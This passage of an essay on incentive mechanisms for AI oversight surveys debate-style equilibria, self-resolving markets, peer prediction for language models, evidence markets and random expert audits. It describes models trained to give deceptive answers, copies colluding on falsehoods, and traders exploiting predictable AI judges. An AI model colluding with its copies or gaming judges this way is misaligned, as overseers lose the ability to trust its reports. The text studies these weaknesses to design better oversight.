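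In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's equilibrium result, every copy anticipates the others. The first copy provides information that no later copy can profitably undermine, because a further copy could answer any such attempt. The later copies then add nothing. If several pieces of information meet this condition, the first copy picks the one that looks most valuable to an evaluator who has seen nothing else, so the evaluator's first impression still determines which one is provided.

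### The cost of defence

The mechanism can also suppress a true claim. In another of Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's examples, an evaluator chooses between two options, one worth 1 more than the other, and initially favours the worse one. A cheap piece of information points to the better option, another cheap piece seems to refute the first, and a third shows that the refutation is wrong but costs 100 to produce.

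No copy would spend 100 to gain 1. If the first copy made the true claim, a second would dispute it and collect 1, while the first would lose 1. So the first copy says nothing, and the evaluator chooses the worse option. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the loss from bad information can't exceed the cost of defending the good information, but have not done so.

This cost of defence resembles the costs of arbitrage, because in both cases someone knows about an error but finds it too expensive to correct. However, arbitrageurs who can afford to wait are paid when the true value appears, as those who held on in the 3Com case eventually were. In the evaluator example, the missing defence determines how the bet is settled. Even a patient copy with a large bankroll would lose, because the facts would not prove it right at any later date.

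The operator can reduce the problem by raising the rewards. If the rewards in the example were more than 100 times as large, a third copy would be willing to defend the true claim. A second copy would foresee this and not try to refute it, so nobody would have to spend the 100. But the operator would have to pay over 100 for information that improves the decision by 1, and would have to know in advance roughly how much the defence might cost.

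### Self-resolving markets

Several designs try to do without a judge. One is the self-resolving market that Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed to end at random and pay agents according to the final forecast. The last few agents receive a flat fee instead. If an agent changes the forecast from p to q and the final forecast is r, the agent receives

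r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is the LMSR payment with b = 1 and r in place of the outcome. An agent that raises the forecast from 0.50 to 0.80 receives about 0.33 if the market ends at 0.90.

Later agents' private information protects the market against a shared falsehood. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that agents start with the same beliefs and that their private information is independent given the truth. If one agent lies, many later agents will have independent evidence that pulls the forecast back, so the liar should expect a lower payment. Agents too close to the end for this to work receive the flat fee instead. Under these assumptions, honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning no agent gains by lying if all the others are honest.

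The result doesn't guarantee that agents will end up in the honest equilibrium. An agent that repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, but one that corrects it can take a loss. Suppose agents routinely forecast 0.99 for a false proposition. An agent that honestly lowers the forecast to 0.10 will lose 2.2 if later agents return it to 0.99. In a market that paid on the truth, the same correction would gain 4.5.

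Copies of one AI model also violate the independence assumption if they have all run the same tests on a program. The final forecast is then a poor substitute for the truth, because the last copy has little information that the first lacked.

### Peer prediction for language models

Peer prediction compares answers instead of pooling forecasts. It relies on better-informed people being able to predict the answers of less-informed people more easily than the reverse. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this in a talk with a puzzle about a circle of radius 1 rolling around a circle of radius 3. Most people say the small circle turns three times before it returns to its starting point, but the correct answer is four. Someone who knows this can often guess that others will say three, while someone who believes the answer is three is unlikely to guess that anyone will say four.

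In Qiu and colleagues' method for language models, a participant earns more the better its answer helps an expert model predict another participant's answer. The prediction is scored by the logarithm of the probability the expert gives to that other answer. Every participant both helps predict and is predicted by every other participant, so n participants and m experts require n²m rounds, including those that pair a participant with itself.

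If all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are related, honest answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected payment. This should stop participants from agreeing on a falsehood. When beliefs differ, the guarantee holds approximately if the groups of participants and experts are large and draw their beliefs from the same population.

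Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 domains. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high and one low peer-prediction score. The scores came from an expert with 135 million parameters and no access to the correct answers, but training on them still recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on the direct judgements of a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well.

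Peer prediction was often better at detecting deception when the expert was much weaker than the participants. Models that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely on other participants' answers, so a misleading answer damages its predictions more and earns a lower score. But in a test with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, correct answers scored slightly lower on average than wrong ones when the expert had 3 or 7 billion parameters.

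Results also varied by subject. The table shows the correlation between average score and average accuracy.

| Subject | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

The scores are therefore most useful in subjects where answers depend on structured reasoning. On general knowledge questions, an operator who trusted the scores would tend to reward the wrong answers.

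The protection can fail when enough participants deceive. In groups of four Llama copies with a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but the deceptive copies scored higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copies still scored higher against two deceivers, and the results were mixed against three. Even with several deceivers in the group, a single copy generally scored higher by answering honestly than by joining them. This makes deception less stable, but a developer who trained on the scores from the larger expert could still reward a dishonest majority.

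Participants can be rewarded for an honest misconception even if nobody colludes. Suppose the expert initially gives a 70% chance that another participant will answer "three" to the rolling-circle puzzle. The expert raises this to 90% after reading an answer of "three", and lowers it to 50% after reading an unexplained "four". If everyone else says three, a participant who says three earns 0.25 and one who says four loses 0.34. A full explanation could help the participant who correctly says four, because it might mention why most people say three. Qiu and colleagues score whole written solutions, usually 300 to 1,000 words, which gives participants room to explain.

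The method also gives a participant no reason to report something that nobody else knows, because such information doesn't help the expert predict the other agents' answers. This is a serious weakness for oversight, since a flaw that only one agent has found is often what the supervisor most needs to hear about. In their talk, Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group large and diverse, so that collusion is harder and no participant can be sure its information is unique. They describe these measures as heuristics, not robust solutions.

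### Settling on submitted evidence

An evidence market relies on material that others can inspect, such as test questions for comparing two language models. This evidence also determines how bets settle, so a trader could influence the result by withholding questions that favour the other side.

Hossain and colleagues limit this with the lottery that settles the market. A trader who holds a share s of the evidence can change the outcomes' chances by a total of at most s divided by the temperature. With two outcomes, a temperature of 0.1 and 5% of the evidence, the limit is 25 percentage points per outcome. Raising the temperature to 1 reduces it to 2.5 points, but a model that answers 70% of the questions correctly would then win the lottery against one that answers 60% correctly only 52.5% of the time. The settlement becomes hard to manipulate because the evidence has so little effect on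 it. Hossain and colleagues point out that the operator can ignore the lottery and read the collected evidence directly.

Fabricated evidence is a bigger danger than missing evidence. Traders can't reliably check one another's submissions through peer prediction, because they have money at stake. Traders who have already bet want to approve only evidence that helps their side, while those who plan to bet later want to reject everything, because each accepted piece lowers b and leaves less for them to earn.

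Hossain and colleagues give the task to a language model instead. Traders who disagree with its decision to accept or reject a piece of evidence can bid a stake for the right to challenge it. The winning bidder submits a written counter-argument, and the model decides again. If the challenge succeeds, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward; otherwise, the stake is lost.

These disputes can correct a careless mistake, but they do little against one that the model makes consistently, because the same model decides the appeal. A trader who knows that the evidence is false but expects the model to accept it twice will not risk a stake on a dispute. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the model remains a "centralized point of failure".

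### AI panels that settle contracts

Replacing one AI judge with several should help if they make different mistakes. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested three language models on 1,189 Kalshi questions with known results. All three read the same retrieved documents, then either voted independently or answered again after reading one another's reasoning.

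| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after deliberation | 76.1% |

Voting helped very little because the models tended to fail on the same questions, with error correlations between 0.53 and 0.69. Deliberation made the panel less accurate, which Kota attributes to confident models persuading others to abandon correct answers. Of the 1,170 questions that both methods completed, the weighted vote alone was right on 117, the deliberating panel alone was right on 37, and both were wrong on 164.

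Such a panel can avoid many errors by passing on the questions it is least certain about. Kota ranked the questions by whether the models agreed and how confident they were. On the 47% where the panel was most certain, it was right 97.9% of the time. The overall figures imply that it was right on only about 71% of the rest, which Kota would send to human reviewers. Even if those reviewers were always right, about 1% of all the contracts would settle wrongly.

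That remaining 1% matters more in a market than in an ordinary test. If traders can run the same models, they can predict which false statements the panel will unanimously accept. They would then buy contracts on those statements, raising the price until it implied that the statements were very likely true, and the operator would have no reason to send them to a human.

Human reviewers can also be too slow or not skilled enough for the questions they receive. Kota's reviewers would check public events, which they can usually look up. Among subjects with at least ten questions, the panel did worst on companies (58% correct) and best in areas such as sports (93%), where results are well documented. Oversight questions about new research may have even less documentation than those about companies.

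### Random expert audits

An operator that lacks the resources to find the truth on every question may still be able to find it on some. Suppose experts thoroughly investigate a random 5% of questions after trading ends. The effect on prices depends on what happens to bets on the other 95%.

Having experts audit a few questions hardly helps if the judge's opinion settles the rest. Suppose a contract would be worth 0.20 if settled by the truth and 0.90 if settled by the judge's opinion. A 5% chance of an audit lowers its price only from 0.90 to 0.865. If the operator instead cancels all bets on unaudited questions and returns the stakes, traders can gain or lose only when an expert has found the answer. The contract is then worth 0.20 to them, however rare the audits are.

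Audits of this kind give agents a reason to break with a shared falsehood. Suppose every other agent has agreed to keep the price at 0.90. With b = 100, an agent that lowers it to 0.20 expects to gain 136 credits if the question is audited and nothing otherwise, or 6.8 on average. The gain doesn't depend on persuading the judge or the other agents. The experts must choose questions at random and only after trading has closed, because agents that could predict the audits could still agree on falsehoods for the unaudited questions.

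The main drawback of rare audits is that they shrink every incentive in the market. The program check discussed earlier is worth 19.9 credits when every question settles on the truth, but about 1 credit when only 5% do. The computing power for a check costs 30 credits either way. Pushing a bad plan's price from 0.30 to 0.80 would cost a manipulator 2.9 credits on average instead of 58.3.

The operator could multiply b by 20 to compensate. Its average payments would not change, because it would pay 20 times as much on one question in 20. But b would have to be about 3,000 to make the check worthwhile, and an agent with 100 credits could then raise the price of a flaw only from 0.05 to 0.08. Agents would need much larger bankrolls, which would also help manipulators.

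Market making has no bankrolls, so it can use rare audits more easily. The developer could train M to predict the experts' findings on the audited questions, and could ignore the judge's opinions on the rest. With 10,000 questions and a 5% audit rate, M would have about 500 expert answers to learn from. Because the audited questions are a random sample, M could not learn to treat them differently, though it might learn to do so with flaws that an operator had planted.

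An audit can catch only the flaws that experts could find with enough time and money. If they can't find a flaw, the audited contract settles as "no flaw", and traders who expect this will price it for that outcome. The expert is then another judge whose mistakes traders can predict, though probably one who makes fewer of them.
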